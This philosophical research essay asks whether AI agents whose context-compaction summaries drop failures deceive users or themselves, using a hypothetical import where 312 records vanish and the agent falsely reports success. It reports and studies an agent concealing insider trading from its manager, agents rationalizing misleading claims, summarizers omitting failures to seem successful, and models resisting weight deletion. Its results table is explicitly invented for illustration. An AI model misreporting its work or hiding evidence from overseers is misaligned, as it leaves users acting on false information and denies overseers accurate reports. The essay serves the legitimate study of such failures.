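The number of omissions alone can't show whether failures are left out for a motive. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 coding sessions, and on average the reports left out 90.6 percent of the actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so most failures would go unmentioned even without bias. The paired transcripts suggested earlier avoid this problem, and they can test for a motive if the experimenter varies what the summarizer reads about grading.

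Suppose a researcher prepares 1,000 transcripts of data imports, each in two versions. In one version, the database rejects 312 records. In the other, it stores 312 records in a second table. The messages reporting these events are the same length and appear at the same point in the transcript. The second version contains no failure, but the fact is just as important to include in the summary, because a sales report that ignores the second table will be wrong. The researcher has the same model summarize all 2,000 transcripts three times, each time with a different statement about grading.

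In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), annotators judged separately whether a report mentioned a fact and whether it said enough to answer a question about that fact. "Some records needed attention" mentions the rejection but wouldn't let the actor tell the user how many records are missing, so the researcher should count a summary like this as an omission. Scorers shouldn't know which grading statement the summarizer received.

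Here are some invented results:

| What the summarizer reads about grading | Rejections omitted | Second tables omitted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will grade the work | 24% | 20% | 4 points |
| A grader will read only the final report | 38% | 21% | 17 points |
| A grader will check the database | 15% | 20% | −5 points |

The 4-point difference without grading is a bias, but it could arise without a motive. When a grader reads only the report, the difference grows by 13 points, although the events are the same. Each percentage is based on 1,000 summaries, so the margin of error on those 13 points is about 5 points either way, and chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The last row helps rule out the idea that any mention of grading makes summaries rosier.

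A skeptic could say that the summarizer took the statement about the final report as an implied request for a favorable one and complied. To test this, the researcher should also try wordings that explicitly ask for accuracy. The model might also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

Even if the result is negative, training may have fixed a bias so firmly that the prompt no longer affects it. To check for this, a developer could train two copies of a model, one rewarded on the report and the other on the state of the database, and compare their summaries. The developer could then leave the summary tokens out of training, as Li and colleagues did, to find out whether the bias comes from rewarding the summaries themselves.

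### The missing rows

Even clear evidence that the summarizer left the failure out for a motive would be evidence only about the summarizer, which isn't wrong about the import. For one call to have both the motive and the false belief, the actor has to do more than trust its summary.

Suppose the actor counts the rows at step 75 and gets 11,688. Its context still contains the size of the customer file (12,000 records) and the sentence "The customer import was run." The actor writes that the 312 missing rows could mean that some records failed to import. Then, although nothing in its context mentions duplicates, it writes that the missing rows are probably duplicates that the database merged, so the import is complete. It tells the user that all the records are in.

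This one call could meet all six of Mele's conditions. Its belief is false, and the row count is better evidence of a shortfall than of a complete import. The actor has just acknowledged that some records may have failed, and it reached its conclusion through reasoning that looks like a careful check. If a motive biased its reading of the count and that reading led to the belief, the remaining conditions are met too. Meeting them doesn't require treating two calls as one subject. Compaction contributes only by removing the database's explicit rejection, which leaves the actor with evidence ambiguous enough to explain away.

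Unequal penalties for errors could account for the explaining away. If training has, in effect, penalized wrongly reporting a shortfall four times as heavily as wrongly reporting completion, then by the formula above the actor needs just over 20 percent confidence that the missing rows are duplicates.

Mele calls this route *negative misinterpretation*. A desire leads someone to discount evidence that they would otherwise easily recognize as counting against the belief. In his example, Rex, like the philosopher with the rejection letter, explains away the referees' criticisms. A few days later he rereads them more impartially and sees that they were right.

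A researcher can create the impartial reader by giving the actor's context to a fresh call of the same model and presenting the work as another agent's. Suppose that in 200 cases the fresh call treats the missing rows as a probable failure 180 times, and the actor does so only 110 times. The evidence is the same, so the 35-point gap must come from whose work it is supposed to be or from what depends on the answer. If the two calls accept the explanation that the missing rows were duplicates equally often, the actor has made an ordinary mistake.

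Agents already reason in a similar way. *Trilemma* (2026) tests how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task. In one run, an agent reads a private message in which Carol calls herself "substantially underprepared" for a task. The agent first admits in its reasoning that describing her as strong for that task would contradict her own assessment, but later concludes that doing so is "not a lie". About half of the runs in which agents misdirected others ended in this kind of reasoning or a variant in which the agent answers a substitute question. But the agent could accept that the statement is defensible without believing that Carol is well prepared, whereas the actor at step 75 would have to believe that the records are in.

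The actor's written reasoning doesn't prove that it believes the duplicates story, because such reasoning can be unfaithful to what actually produces a model's answers. The story might be a pretext, in which case the actor has lied to the user rather than deceived itself. One check is to copy the context as it stands after that reasoning and ask the copy how many of the 12,000 customers are missing from the database, adding that only accuracy counts and that the user won't see the answer. If the copy says that 312 customers probably failed to import, the actor most likely never believed its report. If the copy sticks to the duplicates story, it is at least behaving as if it believes it.

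Suppose instead that an actor writes that counting the rows might reveal a problem, and for that reason reports success without counting them. On Holton's view, as the Encyclopedia reports it, a person who did this would be willfully ignorant but not self-deceived, because she isn't mistaken about how she formed her belief. The actor with the duplicates story is mistaken about this if it takes a biased explanation for a fair one.

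## Does the summarizer deceive the actor?

The charge that the summarizer deceived the actor depends on what deceiving someone involves, and philosophers disagree about that too. The charge doesn't require the two calls to be one self.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", is too broad. It would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as a deceiver. It would also count Sam as deceiving Joan with his misheard weather forecast, although many philosophers would say that he only misled her. The traditional definition excludes both cases because it requires the deceiver to intend to cause the false belief and to believe that it is false.

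Some philosophers add that a deceiver must cause the false belief through evidence. On this view, Andrew deceives Ben if he gets him to believe in vampires by writing a book that claims to prove they exist, but not if he does so by operating on Ben's brain. Cohen (2017) also narrows the term, arguing in *Manipulation and Deception* that some manipulation causes false beliefs without being deceptive.

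A true sentence can be misleading evidence. When Bill Clinton said "There is no improper relationship", the present tense suggested to listeners that there had never been one. "The customer import was run" could mislead the actor in the same way.

Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews attempts to write such definitions in logic. Let *p* again be "all the records are in the database", with *s* for the summarizer and *a* for the actor. *B* stands for believing, *I* for intending and *E* for bringing about. In this notation the traditional definition comes out as

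$$\neg p \;\wedge\; B_s \neg p \;\wedge\; I_s B_a p \;\wedge\; E_s B_a p$$

In words, *p* is false, the summarizer believes that *p* is false, it intends the actor to believe *p*, and it causes that belief.

If model calls can have beliefs and intentions, the deliberate variant easily meets the first two conditions. We have to infer the intention, because the summarizer wrote only that it wanted the next stage to report success. But the actor's false belief was the summarizer's means of getting that report, and people normally intend the means they choose. The summarizer also causes that belief, even though the actor makes the final inference from "run" to "complete" itself, as Clinton's listeners did with his words.

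Deceiving someone requires that they believe something false. Between steps 60 and 75, the actor may represent nothing about whether every record arrived. If this is deception, it succeeds only when the user asks, after the summarizer's call has ended. That delay is unusual but not absurd, since a forged will can deceive the heirs after the forger is dead.

### Leaving something out

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's "The Intent to Deceive" (1977) defines deception unusually broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it counts four results as deception: the victim gains a false belief, keeps one, loses a true belief, or fails to gain one. Causing any of these is deception by commission, and allowing it is deception by omission. For example, someone who knows that a company forced out its chief executive deceives a friend by omission if he lets the friend believe a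 news story that the executive resigned for health reasons.

Although the summarizer left something out, its part was closer to commission than omission, because it wrote the sentence from which the actor drew its conclusion. In a pure omission, the false belief would come from somewhere else. For example, the harness might have kept an optimistic message from step 40, "Import going well, nearly done", and the summarizer might have left it uncorrected.

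The effect of the omission depends on whether the actor is the same subject as the agent at step 41. If it is, compaction made the actor lose a true belief, as the memory-erasing device does to people in *Men in Black*. If it is a separate subject, the summarizer stopped it from gaining a true belief, as when someone hides a page of the newspaper. Critics reply that neither is deception, because a person who merely lacks a true belief is ignorant rather than mistaken. They seem right if nobody ever asks the actor about the import and the actor never relies on the import being complete.

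Misleading people also differs from not telling them things. Heidenreich lists withholding information separately from deception and gives the example of an estate agent who doesn't mention that the last tenant left because of noisy neighbors. *The morality of deception* defends "a large and principled break" between misleading someone and merely not revealing what one knows, but accepts that silence deceives in some contexts.

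The compaction prompt is part of that context, because it works like a question. Li and colleagues' prompt asks about errors, so a summary that mentions none implies that none occurred, which can mislead if some did. Anthropic's default prompt doesn't ask about errors, so the same omission is much weaker evidence that there were none.

In *When Agents Collude* (2026), an agent running Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, trades on a tip about a merger and then plans a report to its manager, "tactfully omitting any reference to insider information". The report attributes the trade to public market data. When the manager asks whether the agent knew about the merger beforehand, it plans to avoid the subject again. The agent has to keep concealing the tip because the manager can question it directly. A summarizer that deliberately omits something doesn't have this problem, because the user's question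 goes to a different call, which doesn't have the omitted information.

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, it can be unclear whether it disbelieved what it conveyed. *Trilemma* concedes in a footnote that motivated reasoning weakens the case for deception in the strict sense, because the agent's intent and its awareness of the falsehood become open to dispute. If the summarizer had written that the retry probably fixed the problem, and left out the rejection for that reason, it might not have believed that the import fell short.

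### Definitions without intention

Biologists describe deception in animals that presumably don't intend to deceive. A female *Photuris* firefly answers the flashes of males of another species with that species' mating signal, and eats the males that come down to her. She need not know that she is misleading them.

*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (Krstić, 2023) extends this approach to people. Krstić holds that behavior is deceptive if its function is to mislead. A behavior's function is the past effect that explains why it spread or persisted. Someone who also intends to mislead is deceitful. Women in Renaissance Venice widened their pupils with belladonna because large pupils looked beautiful. Krstić thinks the widened pupils looked beautiful because they gave a false impression of sexual arousal, which the women couldn't have known. On his account, the women were deceptive but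 not deceitful.

The tilt variant can fit this account well. If users in training were satisfied because they wrongly believed the work was finished, the function of the omissions is to mislead. But suppose leaving out failures made summaries shorter, and the agents did better work with the extra room. The summarizer would have the same habit and the actor would give the same false answer, but the habit's function would be to save space. A developer with the training records could check which happened by comparing what satisfied users believed with the actual state of their projects.

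*AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by Boyuan Chen and Jiaming Ji, adapts the biological approach to AI systems. It defines a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the signaler's, acts rationally on that belief, and so benefits, or could benefit, the signaler. The survey explicitly includes cases where one language model misleads another. To tell deception from ordinary error, it proposes checking whether the signal becomes more likely when it benefits the signaler more, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether it changes what the receiver believes and does.

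The summarizer's call is over by step 75, so it is hard to see how the summarizer could benefit. The benefit has to go to something that lasts longer, such as the model whose outputs are rewarded in training. The definition also doesn't require intentions, but it does refer to the signaler's belief, so a call with no beliefs couldn't satisfy it.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) calls an output deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the system and misleading the recipient benefits the system by helping it follow its instructions. The import story barely qualifies in any variant, because "The customer import was run" doesn't state the opposite of the truth and hiding the rejection doesn't help get customers into a database. The case would be stronger if the prompt had told the agent to keep the user satisfied.

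| Definition | Space variant | Tilt variant | Deliberate variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional: intentionally causes a belief it takes to be false | No | No | Yes |
| Chisholm and Feehan: causes or allows a false belief, even unintentionally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Krstić: the function of the behavior is to mislead | No | Yes, if omissions were rewarded because they misled | Yes |
| *AI Deception*: misleads to the signaler's benefit, as a recurring pattern | No | Probably | Not shown by a single run |
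| Taylor and Bergen: misleads in order to follow instructions | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Chisholm and Feehan's definition is too broad to be much use here, since it would count every harmful loss of information as deception. The choice of definition matters most in the tilt variant. Krstić's definition seems the best of these for trained systems, because it depends on why the omissions persisted and doesn't require anyone to guess at a hidden plan.

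Taylor and Bergen's experiment also suggests a test. They had 18 models, most of them now old, play simple two-player games in which the model chose a move and sent the other player a message about it. In one condition the other player had already moved, so a false message could achieve nothing. Every model misrepresented its moves in at least some conditions, and models generally did so more often when a false message could help them. Similarly, a researcher could tell the summarizer in half the runs that its summary will go into an archive and that no later call will read it. If it omits just as many failures in those runs, it probably isn't trying to influence a reader. It could still be deceptive in Krstić's sense, since a habit can keep its function even where it achieves nothing.

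### Another's word or one's own memory?

All this treats the summary as testimony, in which one speaker informs another. But agent developers usually call it memory. When people say their memory deceived them, they don't mean that someone else set out to mislead them. If the summary is the actor's own memory, there is no second party to deceive the actor.

In "Content Preservation" (1993), Tyler Burge argued that we are entitled to rely on memory and testimony in similar ways. Someone working through a long proof can rely on her memory of the earlier steps without adding a premise that her memory is reliable, because memory preserves each step along with whatever justification it had. Burge held that a hearer is likewise entitled to accept what someone presents as true, as long as she understands it and has no stronger reason to doubt it. The actor may therefore accept that the import was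 run, whether the summary is memory or testimony.

Burge's default doesn't obviously cover what the actor inferred from what the summary didn't mention. That inference depends on the summary being complete, which an actor shouldn't assume without some evidence about the summarizer.

Jennifer Lackey requires more than Burge does. In *Learning from Words* (2008), she holds that the speaker's statement has to be reliable and that the hearer needs some positive reason to accept it, but that the speaker doesn't have to believe it. Her example is a teacher who privately believes in creationism but teaches evolution accurately, and whose pupils learn it from her. By the same reasoning, an actor could learn from a summarizer that has no beliefs. But the actor would need a reason to trust the summary, such as a record of the summarizer's past accuracy or a row count that matches the summary, and it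 often has neither.

Lackey has also argued that memory can do more than preserve justification. If a person isn't justified in holding a belief because she has reason to doubt it, the belief can become justified once that reason goes away. This is awkward if compaction is a kind of remembering. At step 45, the rejection message would have made it unreasonable to believe that the import was complete, but by step 75, after compaction has removed the message, the same belief may look reasonable. One could deny that a reason for doubt loses its force when software deletes it, but forgetting raises the same problem for people.

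It is reasonable to treat the summary as testimony because another call, with the whole history available, selected and reworded what the actor receives. The fact that the actor has to read the summary doesn't support this, since everything in a model's context is text, including its own recent messages. Human memory also selects and rewords, so the line between memory and testimony isn't sharp. Still, the actor is much like someone starting a shift with a colleague's handover note. People could hardly act if they checked every memory, but checking such a note before telling a customer that all is well is ordinary care.

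### If the calls believe nothing

Skeptics would reject most of the discussion so far because they doubt that a model call believes or intends anything. Berger and Dung's *Mask or Mind?* (2026, work in progress) sorts skeptical views into families. On the "parrot" view, a model only continues text according to statistical patterns, and describing its output in terms of beliefs is misleading. If so, the import story involves neither deception nor self-deception. The rejection went missing as a column might when someone exports a spreadsheet. The developer can add a required field for errors or have the harness count the rows, and either would be a good idea on any view.

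Other skeptics think that talk of beliefs is useful as long as it is about a character. Murray Shanahan and colleagues compared a language model to a performer in an improvised play, except that the model is "role play all the way down" and has no beliefs of its own behind the role. Proponents of the more recent persona selection view think that training makes the model favor one character, the helpful assistant, and leave open whether the model has a mind of its own. On either view, the model that wrote the misleading summary may be no more deceitful than someone who plays Iago, the liar in Othello.

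The comparison with a play is limited because Othello is also a character, while the user who asks about 12,000 customer records isn't playing a part. Berger and Dung discuss experiments that are closer to the play, in which a model, told that it is a secret agent, tries to deceive its president. Anyone watching can recognize the fiction, and the president exists only inside it.

The main reply to the skeptic is that functional belief is enough. Berger and Dung use David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" for a state that a system has if we can usefully interpret its behavior as a believer's. A single call that writes one page gives us little behavior to interpret, but a researcher can copy its context and ask the copies other questions. If they answer that 312 records are missing and recommend fixing the import before anyone relies on the sales figures, then the summarizer had the quasi-belief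 that the import fell short. If it also had a quasi-intention to hide this, its summaries would change depending on what the reader was going to do. These states explain the false report as well as real beliefs would, but they don't settle whether the summarizer deserves blame or has experiences.

Berger and Dung also distinguish playing a character from realizing one, which means having the character's mental states. They argue that if a model never drops a character, the skeptic must explain why it is still only playing. They cite a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues, which found that models stay in the assistant character during coding and writing tasks but drift from it in philosophical or emotional conversations. Importing records is more like coding, so the claim that the model is only playing a character is harder to defend for the kind of work in which compaction is common.

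In the same study, Lu and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how close the model is to the assistant character, which suggests a way to test for roleplay. If summarizers hide failures because they have slipped into a less honest character, the pattern should shift when they write the misleading summary. If a change in incentives makes them hide more failures while the pattern stays the same, roleplay is a weaker explanation.

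### The user as the real target

The user believes that all the records are in, whatever the summarizer and the actor believe. The deliberate summarizer worried that the work would look unfinished, and the user is the one who would see it that way. On this reading, the summarizer aims to deceive the user, and the actor innocently passes the message on, like the future self in Davidson's Reagan example.

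The summarizer never addresses the user, but that needn't rule out deceiving them. The Encyclopedia's entry gives the example of someone who knows that the FBI is listening to a phone call and says something false for the agents to overhear. Heidenreich's checklist requires an addressee, so under it the summarizer would not count as deceiving the user. Neither would an accountant count as deceiving investors if she put false figures into a speech for her unsuspecting boss to read to them, which suggests that the requirement is a mistake.

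An innocent messenger may have no beliefs about what the message says, like a courier with a sealed letter, or may believe it and answer questions in her own words, like a press officer given a false briefing. The actor resembles the press officer, because it turned "run" into an assurance about every record. The summarizer then deceives both the actor and the user, the actor in order to deceive the user. Someone who doubts that the actor has beliefs can treat it as a courier instead, but the summarizer would still have to intend, or at least quasi-intend, to deceive the user.

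The actor itself misleads the user without deceiving them, on most accounts. Krstić discusses a similar case of Mele's, in which Mele told his son that some keys were on his desk, sincerely but wrongly. Mele thinks he deceived his son unintentionally. Krstić replies that the function of sincerely reporting one's beliefs isn't to mislead, and this seems the better description of the actor too. (The law has its own rules for people who unknowingly pass on a fraud.)

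If the user is the only target, the summarizer has no need to fool a cooperative actor. It could record the 312 rejections and add "don't mention this to the user", and the actor would then knowingly help deceive the user. A researcher could test whether the user is the only target by telling the summarizer that the next call will follow any instruction in the summary. If the summarizer still leaves out the rejections, it may be trying to fool the actor as well, or it may expect developers to read the summary and notice such an instruction.

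The user can also accidentally help sustain the false belief, much as the people around a self-deceiver may become accomplices in the self-deception (Wehofsits, 2023, *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*). Suppose the user replies, "Great, then send the sales reports to the board." The harness adds this message to the history, and at the next compaction a new summarizer reads that the user is treating the import as complete. It may then record the import as confirmed, and the false belief can persist without any later call having to hide anything.

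## Can the whole system be self-deceived when neither call is?

By the time the sales reports go to the board, no call in the run has to be hiding anything. If anything is still deceiving itself about the 312 records, it must be larger than a single call. People talk about organizations this way. They might say a company refuses to see that its product is dangerous, even if no employee both knows of the danger and denies it.

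### What "self" could refer to

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review candidates for the mind, if any, that we interact with when we use a language model. The *model* is the abstract function fixed by an architecture and its trained parameters. A *physical instance* is a piece of hardware running that function. A *virtual instance* is the model as it takes part in one conversation, regardless of which hardware runs it. A *thread* is a series of virtual instances, each of which receives the conversation's context from the one before. They add two candidates of their own, which combine a persona, the character that the model adopts, with either a model or a virtual instance.

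| Candidate | Same model for both calls | Two-model setup |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Includes both calls, along with every other call to that model | Separates them |
| Physical instance | Includes both only if the same hardware happens to run them | Separates them |
| Virtual instance | Includes both only if the conversation survives compaction | Separates them |
| Persona of a model or instance | Includes both only if they speak as the same character | Separates them |
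| Thread | Includes both if a summary is enough to take over the context | The same |

If the models differ, only the thread can unify the run. Chalmers prefers a view of this kind in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, on which we talk to virtual entities tied to a conversation's memory. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance because of how models process text. For each token, a model stores vectors that later tokens can draw on directly at every layer. They call these links between tokens attention streams. In Llama 3 70B, an older open model, a prediction that follows 100 earlier tokens draws on 64,000 streams. They offer this as a reply to Jonathan Birch, who thinks that successive steps of a conversation share only a transcript and similar weights, and that this is too little for a lasting mind.

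Compaction cuts the streams because the model computes new vectors for the summary's text. By the same arithmetic, a summarizer of that design with 100,000 tokens of history would draw on 64 million links for each token it writes, while the actor would have no links to that history. A compaction method that passed on the vectors themselves would keep some of them. Otherwise, Beckmann and Butlin's best reason for treating a conversation as one mind fails at the point where the rejection disappears. Birch's objection is also stronger here, since the actor doesn't even have the transcript.

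Asking the agent what it is won't settle this question, because what a model treats as itself evidently depends a good deal on what someone has told it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gave models different descriptions of what they are, including one that named only the weights and one that added the agent's tools. Models rejected the deletion of their weights in 19 to 70 percent of responses when the description included tools, and four of the five models rejected it more often when the description named only the weights.

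### What could make two calls one agent

Shared weights are the most obvious link between the two calls and probably the weakest, since every other conversation with the model shares them too. They matter mainly because both calls inherit any tendency to pass over failures that the model learned in training. A different model might have been less likely to accept the summary.

The two calls are also supposed to share goals, as any two colleagues on a project do. But later calls keep a goal only if compaction preserves it. When Wang and colleagues' summarizers dropped the user's instruction to wait before deleting emails, the later calls pursued a different goal from the earlier ones. In the deliberate variant, the goals differ even without such a loss, because the summarizer's goal is to have success reported and the actor's, as far as we know, is to answer the question.

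Information flows only from the summarizer to the actor. A committee member can ask a colleague what "run" was supposed to mean, but the actor has no way to get clarification from the summarizer. Using the same model for both calls doesn't change this.

I put most weight on pressure towards consistency. A person who notices that she holds two incompatible beliefs usually tries to give one up, and she may also feel she has to correct what she told others. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends partly on how robustly a system adapts its behavior to achieve coherent goals. To apply this to a whole run, a researcher could put the database's rejection into a log that the agent opens at step 80. If the run has little unity, the agent might answer the next question correctly without correcting its earlier assurance. In a more unified run,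 it would tell the user that the answer at step 75 was wrong and rebuild the sales reports. The test also works in the two-model setup. I expect the harness to matter at least as much as the weights, because the agent can't correct an answer that is no longer in its context.

That leaves the single voice the user hears, which is easy to produce. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) studied an always-on agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5. Because of a fault in the harness, resumed turns kept the whole conversation but lost the system prompt describing Paul. After some automated status checks, the agent greeted its user as if Paul were somebody else. In one later replication, it dismissed the user's attempt to correct it as "a conversation between [the user] and Paul" that wasn't meant for it.

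The less obvious failures are more relevant to compaction. In ten sessions where the user's message didn't mention Paul by name, the agent carried on normally, so a user would have had no reason to think anything had changed. Yet when asked who was speaking, it identified itself as Claude in all ten. This fault is nearly the reverse of compaction, which usually keeps the system prompt and discards the history. The change of name doesn't show that two minds were involved, since a man who calls himself Napoleon hasn't become a second person. But a continuous voice is poor evidence of a continuous agent, since a company's press office can speak in one voice for thousands of staff.

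By these criteria, the import run is one agent in a fairly weak sense. It pursues a task and can correct itself when the facts reappear, but it doesn't bring its evidence together. Switching the summarizer to a different model removes the shared weights but leaves most of the other links unchanged.

### Beliefs that belong to a group

Perhaps a thin sense is enough, because groups of people are also loosely connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways of attributing beliefs to groups. On the summative reading, "students think tuition is too high" means only that most students think so. On the non-summative reading, the belief belongs to the group itself. Margaret Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members jointly commit to it as a body. A corporate board can commit in this way to whatever the chief executive recommends, even if some members privately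 disagree.

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) shows how voting can produce such a gap. Suppose the harness had three calls vote on three claims about the import: the agent read the whole file, it sent every record it read, and the database stored every record it received. Each call votes against a different claim, so every claim passes two to one, and the harness infers that all the records are in the database. Each call would deny this conclusion, so if the system believes it, no call shares that belief.

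The original import isn't like that, since the actor does believe that the records are in. But neither call has the full combination that self-deception seems to need. In the tilt variant, the summarizer has the contrary evidence and something like a motive, while the actor has the false belief, so neither call met Mele's conditions on its own. Under the Encyclopedia's non-summative account, which applies to the group rather than to each member, a group deceives itself when attitudes it holds collectively lead it to adopt a false belief despite having evidence against it.

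There is some reason to attribute the motive to the run if training produced the summarizer's tilt by rewarding the outcome of whole runs, the kind of reward Li and colleagues used. A tendency shaped by such a reward serves the run's success, not the summarizer's own call, which ends before the reward arrives. If a summarizer trained only to preserve the record, like Zhang and colleagues', omits failures, the omissions are harder to attribute to a motive of the run. Using a separate summarizer can therefore affect whether the motive belongs to the run, because of how that summarizer was trained.

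### NASA and the O-rings

The best-known case of supposed organizational self-deception is NASA before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Trivers's *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* builds on an analysis by the physicist Richard Feynman. In the 1960s NASA had public support for going to the moon and no reason to hide anything from itself. Afterwards it had a five-billion-dollar bureaucracy to keep busy, and it sold the shuttle to Congress as cheap when it was very expensive. On this account, misleading outsiders made NASA bad at handling unwelcome facts internally.

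Trivers's most telling example is NASA's analysis of O-ring damage, which had occurred on seven of 24 flights. NASA's Safety Unit set aside the 17 undamaged flights as irrelevant, and because some of the seven had taken off in warm weather, it concluded that temperature wasn't the cause. Across all 24 flights, damage clearly becomes more likely as the temperature falls. A summarizer could make the same mistake by recording every failure and dropping the successes, so a list of failures can mislead too. NASA also described an O-ring that had burned a third of the way through as having a threefold safety factor.

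Trivers stresses that nobody destroyed the evidence. All twelve engineers at Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, voted against the launch. He compares NASA's leaders to the conscious part of a mind and says the information sat in parts of the organization those leaders couldn't access. This matches his theory of individuals, in which the conscious mind is partly a front presented to other people. A person unaware of the truth doesn't sweat or hesitate when repeating a falsehood. Similarly, an actor that has never read about the rejection won't give it away under questioning, and its written reasoning won't alert a developer. If training penalized agents for detectable lies, it might therefore favor summaries that keep the actor ignorant. That possibility is one of the more interesting reasons to take the comparison seriously.

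The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the launch differently in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers kept patching the O-ring problem, for example with heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept returning from its flights. NASA gradually came to see the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short summary of her book, also lists knowledge scattered across silos, and secrecy within them, among the causes besides schedule pressure.

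There is evidence for both accounts. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, reports that the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly found signs of leaking gas after a cold launch in January 1985 and warned that the cold was a significant factor. He expected his theory to be poorly received because it threatened a year-round launch schedule, and it was, which favors Trivers. But Columbia Magazine reports that before the fatal flight the engineers lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers. Trivers admits that evidence about disasters, always gathered in hindsight, is suggestive and not yet scientific. Leaving out 17 flights could have been an honest mistake, but I find the threefold safety factor harder to explain without a motive.

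Repeated compaction could follow Vaughan's pattern without any bias towards good news. An early summary might contain "312 records rejected, retry failed", the next "some import rejections, no effect on reports so far", and a third only "import run". The problem gets a little less space each time because work has continued without trouble. To distinguish this from motivated omission, a researcher could make the missing records cause a visible error in a sales report just before the third compaction. If the problem had been fading because it seemed harmless, it should appear in the third summary. If the summarizer was protecting a favorable report, it would have more reason to leave the problem out.

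### When the knowing part is gone

Trivers's comparison depends on some people still knowing about the evidence. Notre Dame's *Launching Into Unethical Behavior* describes a meeting on the night before the launch at which Thiokol's engineers linked O-ring problems to low temperatures. NASA's managers could have asked them another question or looked at the other 17 flights. At step 75 of the import run, there is nobody to ask because the summarizer's call is over. If the harness has deleted the old messages, the record of the rejection is gone too. A closer human parallel is an agency whose engineers have all left with their files. We might blame that agency for letting them leave, but we'd hardly say it was deceiving itself about evidence it no longer had.

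Similarly, the Encyclopedia says that if a like-minded community shuts out counter-evidence so thoroughly that a member can't reach it, the member simply has a false belief. Compaction without a saved transcript also puts counter-evidence out of reach, both for the actor and for every later call that works from the same summaries, unless one of those calls counts the rows in the database.

In the searchable setup, the rejection is still on disk. It has been relegated rather than destroyed, which is how Trivers described information at NASA. Whether the run as a whole still *has* this evidence is the kind of question philosophers have discussed using the example of a notebook.

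### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998) describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and sets off. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as a person with an ordinary memory would believe it before recalling it. They limit this claim to texts that a person relies on as Otto relies on his notebook, which he always has with him, can consult easily and trusts. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this is necessary.

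A saved transcript has some of these features. The run always has access to it and can search it quickly, and an earlier call took in the database's message when it arrived. But Otto's notebook serves as a memory because he keeps using it. If he put it in a drawer and never opened it again, we would have little reason to say he still believed what was in it. Likewise, a run whose actor never searches its transcript doesn't believe that 312 records are missing.

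An agent can possess evidence of something without believing it. A hospital with a patient's allergy on file has evidence of the allergy even if the doctor on duty didn't open the file, so we'd blame the hospital for a bad prescription in a way we wouldn't if the patient had never mentioned the allergy. But if access were enough, an agent with a web browser would possess evidence of nearly everything, so I'd limit possession to sources the agent regularly uses. If later calls in a run regularly check the transcript for earlier details, the transcript works as the run's memory, and the run possesses the rejection as evidence even when no call looks it up. If the harness stores the transcript only for the developers, they possess that evidence and the run does not.

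The most suspicious case would be an actor that searches its transcript for almost everything except bad news. The Encyclopedia's Ellen says that she is doing well in biology, but she never looks at her test results and rushes off when her teacher wants to discuss her grades. Suppose an actor searches before answering 80 of 100 questions about file names and customer numbers, but only 30 of 100 questions about whether an earlier step worked. That might be avoidance like Ellen's. Or the actor might see no need to search because "The customer import was run" already looks like an answer. To tell the difference, the researcher would have to compare questions that the summary seems to answer equally fully. If a large gap remained, and grew when a failure would count against the agent, then the run would contain the evidence but selectively keep it from the call that reports. I think "self-deceived"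 would then be a fair description of the run, even though each call on its own was merely careless or ill-informed.

### Isn't this just bad design?

An engineer could accept all of this and still see no use for calling the system self-deceived, because the term doesn't seem to help anyone decide what to change. A system that keeps a record of failures and doesn't consult it before answering is badly designed, and the fix is to add an errors field to the summary or make the actor search the record first.

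I think the engineer is right about most compaction failures. In the space variant, with a required errors field, the summary includes the rejection and the next actor reads it, leaving nothing for self-deception to explain.

The best reply is that the two descriptions lead to different predictions about what happens after the fix. NASA already had a safety unit, the organizational equivalent of an errors field, and on Trivers's account it ended up producing reassurance. If a run's omissions serve a favorable report, a new field may just move them. The summarizer might fill it with "minor import warnings, resolved". If the agent has to record exact error messages, it might run fewer checks so that there are fewer errors to record. A developer who thinks the problem is a missing field will stop once the field is full, while one who suspects something like self-deception will also check whether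 false reports became rarer and whether the agent now looks for trouble less often than before.

The engineer can answer that this is bad training, which is also a design fault. That seems true, and it would be silly to insist on the word "self-deceived" if "trained in a way that keeps evidence from the call that reports" conveys the same meaning. Still, the longer phrase applies to only some badly designed systems. A spreadsheet that drops a column on export doesn't start dropping a different one when somebody repairs it, whereas a system trained this way might start omitting different evidence.

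## Who is responsible for the false report?

Whatever we call the import run, the board now has sales reports with 312 customers missing. Suppose the board closes a regional office because of these reports and discovers the error a month later. "Who is responsible?" could mean what caused the false report, whose job it was to prevent it, or who deserves blame and has to pay. These questions can have different answers. If a pharmacy mislabels a bottle and a nurse injects a patient with the wrong drug, the injection causes the harm, but labeling the bottle correctly was the pharmacy's job, and a court may make the hospital pay.

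### Running the actor again

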